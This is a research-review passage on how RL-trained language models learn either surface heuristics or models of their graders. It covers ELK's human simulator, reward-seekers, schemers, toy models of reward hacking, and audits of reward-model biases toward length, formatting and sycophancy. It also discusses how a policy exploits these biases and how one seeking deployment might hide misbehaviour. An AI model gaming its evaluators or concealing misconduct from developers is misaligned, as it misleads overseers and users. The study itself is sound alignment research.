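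Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the plan. As long as people are right, both reporters give the same answers and have the same training error. When a plan lets the diamond be stolen while the video still shows it in place, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

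If the labels are all correct, the simulator and the translator tie, but mistakes that a model of the raters can predict favor the simulator. Suppose one camera angle leads people to mislabel 200 of 10,000 training examples. The simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the translator is penalized for answering those 200 correctly. Random slips would give the simulator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues mostly set errors aside because they find the tie worrying enough by itself. They look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, so they offer the human simulator as a counterexample and do not forecast how often training would produce one.

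It isn't obvious which reporter would be easier to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. But the simulator also has to both describe how people model the world and do much of the computation a person would. Pretraining on human writing might supply much of this, which would reduce the description length the simulator adds.

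The human simulator is close to a pure evaluator model. Its counterpart in preference optimization is the reward model, which learns from raters' choices, including their mistakes, so one that fits its data perfectly is a human simulator by design. The argument is weaker for the policy, because it can learn by trial and error to benefit from a rater's blind spot.

### Reward strengthens what the policy already does

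Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument against the idea that training makes a policy care about reward. Turner argues that when an action earns reward, training strengthens the computations that produced it, and that this can happen without the network representing or pursuing reward. In one of his examples, a robot has a rule that makes it grab when its trash detector fires near the centre of its view, and rewarding the robot for collecting trash strengthens this rule. After enough training, the robot may have many such rules, each triggered by its own context, and may collect trash very well without modelling the grader.

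Heuristics that a policy learns early may also leave little reward for a later strategy to gain. If these heuristics already earn 0.95 out of a possible 1, a perfect model of the evaluator could add at most 0.05 per answer. If the policy reasons about its evaluator in only one answer out of a thousand, very few samples would contribute that small advantage to the weight updates. The problem resembles gradient starvation in classifiers.

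How much reward remains to be gained is partly an empirical question. Cotra's examples suggest that with human raters there is usually some left, because a policy can nearly always flatter a little more or hide one more flaw. But a policy can also learn to flatter more as a habit. The remaining reward favours modelling the evaluator only if habits can't easily obtain it, for instance because the best response depends on which of many graders is marking.

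A small model by the AI safety group Geodesic makes the timing concrete. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), a policy can fail a task, attempt it faithfully or hack it. Faithful attempts earn 0.8 on average, because the policy is only able to solve 80% of the tasks, and hacking always earns 1. Training changes the score $\theta_i$ of each option in proportion to

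$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the policy tries the option, $r_i$ is what the option earns, and $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. Suppose the policy starts out attempting the task faithfully 10% of the time, hacking 0.1% of the time and failing otherwise. Its average reward is 0.081. The update for faithful attempts is $0.1 \times 0.719 = 0.0719$ and the update for hacking is $0.001 \times 0.919 = 0.0009$, so the less rewarding option gets about 78 times as much reinforcement.

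The policy therefore learns the faithful solution first. Once it uses that solution nearly every time, faithful attempts score no better than average and are reinforced almost no further, while the rare hack still scores 0.2 above average and slowly becomes more common. With exact gradients, the policy always settles on the highest-reward option eventually, although a real run may stop long before that. With small random batches, some of Geodesic's simulated runs sampled the hack early and learned it instead.

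When two options earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common becomes increasingly dominant. Geodesic applies this to a policy's reasoning as well as its actions. Two ways of thinking that lead to the same answers earn the same reward, so the starting mixture determines which one dominates, and the training curves look the same either way. If heuristics and a model of the evaluator earn equal reward, then whichever the policy mostly used before reinforcement learning should prevail.

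### Selection, simplicity and speed

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a framework that can accommodate both Cotra's and Turner's predictions. It treats a policy as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the policy's actions. Training gives more influence to patterns whose actions lead to reward. To predict which patterns will gain influence, one traces the chain of causes from actions to influence. In the paper's example, a coding model's actions determine which tests pass and how a reward model scores the code. These two results add up to the reward, which determines how much influence a pattern has in the deployed model.

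A pattern that aims at reward itself does as well as possible on this chain. Mallen and Shlegeris call this a reward-seeker. A schemer does about as well, because it pursues reward as a means to something that would follow from having influence after training, such as long-term power. But a patchwork of narrower aims can also earn full reward, for example by passing both the correct and the faulty tests and pleasing the reward model. Mallen and Shlegeris call this patchwork a kludge, and it is roughly what Turner's picture predicts. An aim in a kludge can be as crude as a fixed habit that applies in one context.

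Since reward does not distinguish task-specific heuristics from reasoning about the grader, which of them forms depends on other factors. Much of the discussion goes back to Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). Simplicity favours general aims, because one goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than hundreds of separate heuristics. Speed favours heuristics, because a policy that goes straight to an answer uses no computation on working out what the grader wants. Speed also favours a reward-seeker over a schemer, because a schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the reward on every task.

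Counting arguments favor schemers over reward-seekers, because a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming and there are far fewer ways to be a reward-seeker. One commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's essay objected that such counts prove nothing unless they are tied to the functions that neural networks tend to learn, and this seems right. The shortcut experiments support this objection, since the networks used the simple feature even though complex features often far outnumbered it. A schemer's extra reasoning might also degrade during training, because if pursuing reward is always the right move there, the policy never uses the part that checks whether it should.

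These considerations are all qualitative. Simplicity and speed also conflict less than they seem to, because a policy can store the results of its reasoning. Once it has worked out that a grader rewards short functions, it can write them out of habit and reason about graders only on unfamiliar tasks. On familiar tasks, such a policy would be hard to distinguish from a kludge of task-specific heuristics.

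Mallen and Shlegeris's main reason to expect general aims is that the policy has no habit for a new kind of task when training introduces one. If it still knows which actions would earn reward, reasoning about reward succeeds and training reinforces that reasoning. But they acknowledge that developers may use so few kinds of reward, perhaps one reward model and a few sorts of test, that a handful of habits covers nearly everything. Many current models also probably finish training without learning hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

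The framework works poorly if the outcome depends heavily on the order of events. A policy that is penalized a few times for a crude hack may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. Training might also change what a policy believes about its evaluator without changing its aims. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a well-meaning model that loses reward because it won't hardcode the answer to a faulty test. It might conclude that its developers want hardcoded answers. This model would stop hardcoding if its developers convinced it that they didn't want this, whereas a reward-seeker would continue as long as the hack earned reward.

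Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) widens the category of reward-seekers. A fitness-seeker aims at having influence in deployment, or at something that leads closely to it. Reward over a whole task is one such target. Another is the return on a single action, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

When reward comes only at the end and is not discounted ($\gamma = 1$), the return on every action equals the reward for the task, so training cannot distinguish a policy that seeks a high return on its actions from one that seeks a high reward for the task. A policy could also seek deployment, even at the expense of reward. Developers could test for this by truthfully offering the policy high reward for visible misbehaviour. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept, while a policy that sought deployment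 would refuse because it would expect to be replaced if it misbehaved. Developers who keep training away visible reward-seeking may therefore end up with a policy that models both them and the grader.

### Two ways to earn the same reward

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the disagreement into a small dynamical model. An environment here is a kind of task with its own way of awarding reward, and every attempt at a task either involves reasoning about the reward or does not. Asking "What does the grader want?" counts as reasoning about reward, even if the policy has no notion of a numerical score. Expected reward in one environment is

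$$J = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

where $p$ is the probability that the policy reasons about reward, $a$ is its average reward when it does, and $b$ is its average reward when it does not. *Physics of RL* calls $b$ local skill, because it comes from habits that may be useless elsewhere. The skill gap is $a - b$. Learnability is how fast each skill improves with practice, and transfer is how much training in one environment changes the same quantity in another.

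To see which way $p$ moves, write it as $p = \sigma(z)$, with the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Training raises $J$ by moving $z$ along the slope

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = p(1-p)(a-b)$$

Since $p(1-p)$ is always positive, $p$ rises when reasoning about reward earns more reward than local skill and falls when it earns less. The same factor scales how fast $p$ changes. It is 0.25 when the policy reasons about reward half the time and 0.0099 when it does so 1% of the time, so this reasoning spreads about 25 times more slowly when it starts out rare, even if it earns more reward.

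Meanwhile the gap changes, because each attempt gives practice only to the skill it uses. If $a = \sigma(x)$ and $b = \sigma(y)$, the slopes for the two skills are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = p\,a(1-a), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial y} = (1-p)\,b(1-b)$$

In an invented case with $p = 0.01$, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, reasoning about reward earns 50% more than local skill, but the policy's average reward is only 0.402 because it rarely reasons that way. Both $a(1-a)$ and $b(1-b)$ equal 0.24, so the push on local skill is 99 times as strong as the push on skill at reasoning about reward. If the two skills are equally learnable, local skill catches up when $p$ has risen from 1% to about 1.003%, and $p$ then declines. Turner's prediction holds in this case even though reasoning about reward was the better strategy at the start.

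*Physics of RL* finds two ways for reasoning about reward to prevail over local skill in a single environment. The initial gap can be large and local skill slow to improve, or there can be no initial gap but reasoning about reward improves fast enough to overtake local skill.

### The critical number of environments

Training on many environments can speed up changes in the policy's tendency to reason about reward, because what it learns about reasoning in one environment can carry over to others. Suppose there are $N$ environments like the one above, that a greater tendency to reason about reward in one carries over fully to the rest, and that local skill does not carry over at all. Training on each environment then changes $z$ in the same direction, so $z$ moves $N$ times as fast, while each local skill improves no faster than before.

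To keep the calculation short, hold $a$ at 0.6. Dividing the rate of change of $p$ by the rate of change of $b$ gives

$$\frac{dp}{db} = N\,\frac{p^2(1-p)\,(a-b)}{b^2(1-b)^2}$$

Integrating from the starting point, where $p = p_0$ and $b = 0.4$, to the moment when local skill catches up at $b = 0.6$ gives

$$\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{p} + \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \approx 0.329\,N$$

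The solution for $p$ is the highest share of attempts that ever involve reasoning about reward.

| Environments | Peak share of attempts that reason about reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.003% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 2.8% |
| 300 | 22% |
| 312 | 50% |
| 400 | over 99.9% |

*Calculated from the invented figures above, with a starting share of 1%.*

Reasoning about reward barely increases with up to 200 environments, but it dominates by 400. The critical number, at which the policy reasons about reward in half of all attempts, is about 312. If the policy starts by reasoning about reward in 0.1% of attempts, the critical number is about 3,060, and if it starts at 10%, it is 31. Cutting the starting share to a tenth therefore raises the critical number about tenfold, which gives a straight line on log-log axes. The simulations in *Physics of RL* also produced a roughly straight boundary.

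The result depends on unequal transfer. If local skill also transferred fully, $b$ would improve $N$ times as fast too, $N$ would cancel from the equation, and 400 environments would give the same answer as one. If the skill of reasoning about reward transfers along with the tendency to do it, fewer environments are needed, because $a$ then rises while local skill is still catching up.

*Physics of RL* also models environments that differ from each other as points in a space, where transfer weakens with distance and starting skills and learnabilities vary at random. In runs with up to 10,000 environments, reasoning about reward still became more common as the number of environments grew, provided that it helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skill. The critical numbers mean little, because the author rescaled the distances in each version of the space to bring those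 numbers into a convenient range.

### What the toy model leaves out

The author calls several of the simplifications strong and unrealistic: getting better at a task in one way does not help with the other, effects from different environments simply add up, and the tendency to reason about reward is a single number. Training also uses all the environments at once, although the author reports that a sequence of increasingly hard ones gives similar results.

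The author thinks it would be hopeless to check these assumptions one by one in existing training runs and proposes smaller experiments. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward helps, fine-tune a language model to do it more often, and then train on each environment separately to measure transfer. Training on larger and larger sets of environments would show whether the model needs less of the initial fine-tuning as variety grows. Measuring the skill gap would take some care, because if a policy thinks about its grader mainly when a task is hard, comparing attempts with and without such thoughts would make the thoughts look harmful.

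Adding a penalty for reasoning changes the long-run outcome. Suppose developers penalize long responses, so that thinking about the grader lowers reward by $c$ per attempt. Then $p$ rises only while $a - b > c$. Both skills can in principle reach the maximum, and as they approach it $a - b$ shrinks to zero, so even a tiny penalty eventually makes $p$ fall. A policy might then reason about its grader in the middle of training and later replace that reasoning with habits, in which case it would learn some heuristics after the evaluator model.

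Learning skills takes resources too, and the commenter pointed out that this can favour reasoning about reward, because one general skill may take fewer resources to learn than hundreds of local ones that earn the same reward. Resource demands therefore work against reasoning about reward if the main burden is using it, but favour it if the main burden is learning many separate habits.

The same commenter suggested that reasoning about reward may be parasitic on local skill. Knowing that a grader runs hidden tests is of little use to a policy that can't write the program. The author had already described a variant in which better local skill also improves attempts that reason about reward, and concluded that such reasoning would spread more easily, whereas the commenter thought that it might not be worth learning. Both can be right. Suppose that knowing the grader rescues a fraction $g$ of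 the attempts that local skill would fail, so that

$$a = b + g(1-b)$$

The gap is $g(1-b)$, which is never negative, so $p$ never falls if thinking about the grader carries no penalty. With a penalty $c$, $p$ falls once $1-b$ drops below $c/g$. For example, if $g = 0.5$ and $c = 0.02$, $p$ starts to fall when local skill $b$ exceeds 0.96.

Another problem is that abilities can carry over widely without having anything to do with reward, as in the commenter's example of arithmetic. Variety in training might mainly strengthen general abilities such as careful reading and planning, which are on the "local" side of the equation only because the model has no other category for them. The better these abilities carry over, the weaker the case that variety leads to reasoning about the grader.

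### What each prediction requires

Surface heuristics apply across topics, contrary to the toy model's assumption that they are local. If one reward model scores every prompt and favours length, longer answers score higher on cooking questions, legal questions and everything else. Adding topics therefore doesn't help a learned model of the evaluator outperform the length heuristic, which carries over just as well. Adding evaluators with conflicting preferences would help, because a heuristic that raises the score from one would lower it from another. The policy must also be able to tell from the prompt which evaluator is judging, since otherwise it can't use reasoning about the evaluator to choose its answer.

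Turner's prediction therefore looks strongest for ordinary preference optimization with a single reward model, where habits can earn most of the available reward. It also requires that the policy rarely thinks about its evaluator at the start of training, or gains little from doing so. Under those conditions, the policy learns surface heuristics first, and longer training may only entrench them.

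Training produces heuristics first, then replaces them if they stop improving while more reward is available, as when Geodesic's faithful policy levels off at 0.8. Cotra's prediction holds only if the remaining reward comes from evaluators' mistakes and those mistakes vary too much from case to case for a simple habit to exploit. Training also has to last long enough, and the policy has to try the better strategy often enough for training to reinforce it. Reinforcement learning on thousands of coding tasks, each with its own tests, comes closer to these conditions than training on chat ratings does.

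A policy could also model its evaluator from the start, but the pretrained model would already have to reason about graders in a sizeable share of its attempts. It may do so because its pretraining data included a lot about how developers train and test models like it, or because its prompts describe the marking scheme. In the worked example, a starting share of 10% lowered the critical number of environments to 31. Such a policy might infer that a particular grader rewards long answers before it had formed a habit of writing them.

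## What preference data and reward models reward

How much a policy gains by modelling its evaluator depends on how much reward is left once it has learned simple habits. Researchers can measure part of this without training a policy, by showing an evaluator two answers to the same prompt and recording which one it scores higher. They have tested human raters, reward models and language-model judges this way. Language-model judges are general chat models prompted to pick the better of two answers.

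### Pairs that differ in one feature

Longer answers may also contain more useful material, so a difference in average length between winning and losing answers is weak evidence that length itself is rewarded. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used pairs that differ mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite the answer with more of the feature, such as jargon. Rewriting also introduces unintended changes, so they had GPT-4o rewrite the altered answer again to remove the jargon. They then compared the two rewritten versions and ignored the original, so the unintended changes should roughly cancel.

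They made 100 pairs for each of five features and took the majority view of three people on each pair. They then gave the pairs to four open reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, and to three language-model judges.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models didn't favour it on average, but they didn't penalize it as people did. They scored the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings differed from people's on more than half of those pairs. They also scored the more structured answer, typically one with a list, higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often, so a policy that turns prose into lists would be rated higher by both.

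Language-model judges and reward models differed on sycophancy. The judges picked the answer that agreed more with the user in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models picked it slightly less often than people did, but they were poor at predicting when people would prefer it. They disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of these pairs, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

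People may have rejected many of the longer answers because they were badly written. In the paper's example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one about "muscular fortification through resistance training". The length result is therefore best read as evidence about padding. The samples are also small, and the three human judges for vagueness were the researchers.

Some of these biases have a visible source in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat those without it 54.4% of the time. The length bias is harder to explain this way, because length's correlation with winning was about the same in the training sample as in the new pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version. The reward models may have learned to favor length from pretraining, or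 from features that tend to accompany length.

### Formatting, and how few examples it takes

Formatting allows a cleaner test because researchers can remove bold type or emojis without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made 200 pairs of responses, with and without the formatting, for each kind of formatting. An evaluator that ignored formatting would prefer the formatted version about 50% of the time.

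| Evaluator | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (language-model judge) | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 87.25 |
| Skywork-Critic (writes a verdict) | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 75 |
| FsfairX (ordinary reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM (scores several qualities separately) | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 27 |

*Percentage of pairs in which the formatted version won, with ties counted as half, from Zhang and colleagues.*

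All four evaluators favour bold type, so a policy could learn to use it everywhere without knowing which evaluator was scoring it. Responses with emojis win 97% of the time with one evaluator but 15% with another, a conflict that would reward a policy for telling evaluators apart.

Attempts to remove one bias can strengthen another. FsfairX's developers retrained its successor on data meant to counter several known biases, but not format bias. The successor preferred lists in 84% of pairs, up from 68.5% for FsfairX.

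Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data creates a format bias. They started with 71,600 comparisons, deleted every example that contained the formatting, and added pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted version marked as the winner. A reward model trained without the added pairs preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding about 500 biased list pairs, or 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. The same share of biased pairs for bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Even about 100 list pairs, or 0.14%, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%.

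This is roughly what the description-length account predicts. "Prefer the list" is a very short rule, and nothing else could explain which answers won in the added pairs. But the experiment also made the rule unusually easy to learn, because the cleaned data contained no lists, so no answer with a list ever lost. In ordinary preference data, losing answers contain lists too, so 100 extra pairs would probably teach a reward model much less. Policies trained against the biased reward models also picked up the formatting. The next section covers experiments of that kind.

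### Biases that yield to a simple correction

Developers have known about length bias for years and have tried to train it away. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four near the top of a standard benchmark and one older. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer of nearly 480 words. A reward model that ignores length should rank the correct answer above the wrong one just as often with padding as without.

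The older reward model did no better than chance at picking the correct answer over the wrong one when the correct answer was unpadded, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models were instead more likely to rank a wrong answer first when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to stop them from rewarding length, and seem to have overcorrected. A policy trained against one of these models could earn more reward by being brief, which is as much a surface heuristic as padding.

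All five models also penalized hedging. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the correct answer, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the one without the hedge higher.

Fein and colleagues then sorted the biases by how easily they could remove them. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over examples with a feature, subtracted the average over examples without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$. They removed that direction from the activity $h$ before the model computed its score:

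$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

They call a bias low-complexity if this reduces it without harming accuracy. Length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list met this definition. Sycophancy did not, nor did a weak tendency to reward or penalize text that resembles the output of particular language models.

The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model got right on its own. The user's message then suggested a wrong answer. The four newer models gave that wrong answer the higher score in 24%, 31%, 43% and 58% of cases, and the older one in 63%. Removing the direction for agreement made the models less likely to agree with mistaken users, but it also had drawbacks, such as less agreement with users who were right.

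"Complexity" here means how hard a bias is to remove from a finished reward model, not how much training a policy needs to exploit it. Agreeing with whatever the user suggests could be very easy to learn. But unlike with length, a policy has to use the user's message to get the reward for sycophancy. The reward model is therefore rewarding tailoring, although a simple rule for identifying the user's opinion would be enough.

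### Predicting the winner without reading the answers

An evaluator can predict human choices fairly well without examining what the answers say. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Style over Substance*, using a dataset in which people watched a video clip and chose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in it, written by seven AI systems in all. They trained a simple classifier only on the length of each description and the name of the system that wrote it. It scored 65.8 on a measure where guessing gives about 50. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained to judge the text scored 66.5, and one that also received video and audio scored 66.8. Length alone gave 56.1, so most of the classifier's improvement over guessing came from the system names.

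The trained judges weren't told who wrote each description, but they could have inferred it from the wording. A separate classifier that used only word frequencies identified the author 99.5% of the time. In about a third of the pairs, people had chosen the description from the system with the worse record. The trained judges still picked the system with the better record in 63–80% of those pairs.

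The audit doesn't show that people chose based on style. A system that usually wins may write more accurate descriptions, so knowing which system wrote a description could be real evidence of its quality. When Yang and colleagues forced a judge to ignore length and authorship, its score fell to about chance, but they note that this may also have removed some evidence of quality. Emotion descriptions also differ from ordinary chat. Still, predicting preferences well doesn't establish that an evaluator checks content, and a policy trained against such an evaluator might only need to imitate the usual winner's writing.

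Ordinary reward models have a similar weakness. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many of them score close to random on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style. People are not always swayed by length and formatting. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from real user votes in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting.

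Grading against a written rubric doesn't remove the bias toward longer answers either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria, but not more of the criteria for avoiding something.

### Style adjustments on public leaderboards

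The largest public record of what users reward comes from leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with one strength $\beta$ per model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, added terms for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\big)$$

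The length entry in $z$ is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, then normalized. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore matters far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The other entries do the same for headers, bold type and lists.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for the three kinds of formatting were between 0.019 and 0.031. If the normalization sets one standard deviation to 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival wins about 56% of the time. With the same advantage in bold type, it wins about 50.5% of the time. Adjusting for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

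Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard based on votes cast during ordinary conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to favour answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought.

Arena later found that tone matters too, with very enthusiastic answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time. Angry or sarcastic answers also did slightly better than neutral ones, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped in the ranking after Arena adjusted for tone and emojis. Arena had earlier complained that Meta should have disclosed that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference"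 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

None of these adjustments can separate style from substance completely, because nobody assigned the styles at random. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, so adjusting for length may penalize some good answers. Style also had different effects in web search than in chat, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, and in August 2025 the site went back to the unadjusted formula for search.

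Voters also miss factual errors, and adjusting rankings for style cannot correct for this. Arena now offers an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking, because checking claims by hand is slow and votes may not reflect it. Song's *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation* compared experts with crowd workers on long answers in seven fields and found that the crowd workers often missed factual errors that the experts caught. When these workers miss an error, their ratings reward the false claim as much as a true one.

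### Data in which length explains little

Length is a poor guide to human choices in some preference data. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) found that the longer reply won only 52.9% of 8,552 test pairs from HH-RLHF, an early public collection of human choices between assistant replies. A small network trained to predict the choices from a language model's internal activity got 64.7% right, about 12 points better than simple rules based on length or on the overall size of that activity.

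In the earlier invented example, the length rule was right 60% of the time. On this data it is right 52.9% of the time and saves about 0.0024 bits per comparison, so a 10-bit length rule would need about 4,100 comparisons to save as many bits as it takes to specify. Kirin's evaluator saves about 0.063 bits per comparison. If a pretrained model could learn something that accurate for less than about 260 bits, the length rule would never be the best choice on this data, even with few comparisons.

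That doesn't show that the network learned a model of the raters, because it may have been picking up the quality of the replies or a mixture of shallow features that includes length. Kirin says the comparison with simple rules doesn't measure how much the network relies on length in other ways. The study also covers only one small family of language models and one dataset.

An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% accuracy because the test always showed the preferred reply first and the network favoured whichever reply came first. This bias was strongest after the second pass through the training data and had gone by the fourth. Over the five passes, accuracy averaged over both orders rose only from 63.7% to 65.3%. Training had shuffled the replies, so their order never predicted the answer, and relying on it would not have improved accuracy in training. A quirk of the test can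 therefore make it look as if a network has replaced a crude rule with a better one between checkpoints.

### From an available exploit to a learned one

An audit can show that an exploit exists, meaning that a certain change to an answer raises its score. Whether a policy finds the exploit also depends on how often it produces that change and how much the score rises. Most of the percentages above measure only how often one answer outscored another, not by how much.

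As in Geodesic's toy model, a common behaviour can spread before a rarer one that gets more reward. A policy that already uses lists in many answers may start using them everywhere long before it falsely claims to have checked sources, even if an audit ranked the false claim as the more serious weakness.

A policy learns from differences among its own answers to the same prompt, so a bias that looks large between carefully constructed pairs may at first give it little signal. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt and found that the correlation between length and reward averaged only about 0.10 in absolute value across their five reward models.

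Audits are also limited to features that somebody thought to test. A policy in training can find others by chance, and it may move towards unusual answers on which nobody has checked the reward model. An audit examines an evaluator at one moment, with no policy learning from it. It can show that the evaluator rewards padding, confidence and agreement, but only observing policies during training can show the order in which they adopt these features and whether they ever represent the evaluator in doing so.

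## Training experiments in which models learn surface exploits

A reward model's slight bias towards lists does little harm when the model compares two finished answers, but it can do much more when a policy trains against it, because each update makes lists more common. Training experiments show which of an evaluator's biases a policy learns and how much it amplifies them.

### How a small bias grows

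The exact solution to the training objective gives an estimate of the growth. Suppose that a reward model adds a bonus $\Delta$ to any answer with a list, and that answers with and without lists otherwise score alike. Dividing the optimal policy's probability of writing a list by its probability of not writing one cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\text{odds}_{\pi^*} = \text{odds}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \times \exp\!\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\Big)$$

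Training can turn a slight rater preference for lists into a policy that uses them in most of its answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, a bonus of 0.2 for lists means that the version with the list wins 55% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the same bonus multiplies the policy's odds of using a list by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so a policy that starts with lists in half of its answers ends with them in 88%.

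| Starting share of answers with lists | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.04$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |

*Share of answers with lists under the optimal policy, for a bonus of 0.2.*

The effect of the bonus depends only on its ratio to the penalty weight. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, as *Reward Bias Substitution* points out. Doubling every score doesn't change the rankings, but it has the same effect as halving the penalty weight, which raises the multiplier in the example from 7.4 to 55.

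How fast a real run approaches this optimum depends partly on the training algorithm. Most of the recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and updates the policy according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. If two answers with lists score 1.2 and two without score 1.0, their values of $A$ are $+1$ and $-1$. With a bonus of 2 instead of 0.2, they would still be $+1$ and $-1$. When the answers to a prompt differ in little else, GRPO pushes as hard on a small bias as on a large one.

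### Reward gains that were mostly length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: human ratings of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical questions (Stack) and synthetic dialogue preferences (RLCD). Both reward and answer length rose in each case.

To split the gain, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. The improvement that length does not explain is

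$$\sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

where $w_b$ is the share of all answers that fall in bin $b$ and $\bar r_b$ is their average reward. If training only moved answers into longer bins, this sum would be zero.

| Dataset | Mean length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
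|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

*Results from Singhal and colleagues. Win rates are against the model before this training, with language models as judges.*

The 2% figure for WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because answers grew so much that few of the new ones fell into the same length bins as the old ones. With three times the KL penalty, the answers overlapped more and the figure rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. On Stack, the starting answers were already close to the length limit, which left less to gain from padding.

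The last column comes from replacing the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward did.

The judges' preference for long answers doesn't fully explain this. Singhal and colleagues also took the longest of eight answers from the starting model. On WebGPT and RLCD, these were longer than the answers from length-only training, yet they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Length-only training without a KL penalty won 53% and 51%. The researchers suspect that the penalty kept the policy from padding answers with repetition, so it learned to write more descriptively instead.

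In the length-only runs, the reward formula contained no information about judges beyond a target length, so the policy could not have learned anything else about them from it. A policy can therefore satisfy judges about as well as an ordinarily trained one without learning to model them, though the ordinarily trained policies may still have learned to do so. Because the study compared models before and after training, it doesn't show whether the gain from length came earlier than the rest.

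Singhal and colleagues also tried to stop answers from getting longer by raising the KL penalty, leaving long answers out of training, or subtracting reward for length. Answers still grew longer in every run that raised the reward, and several runs failed to raise it.

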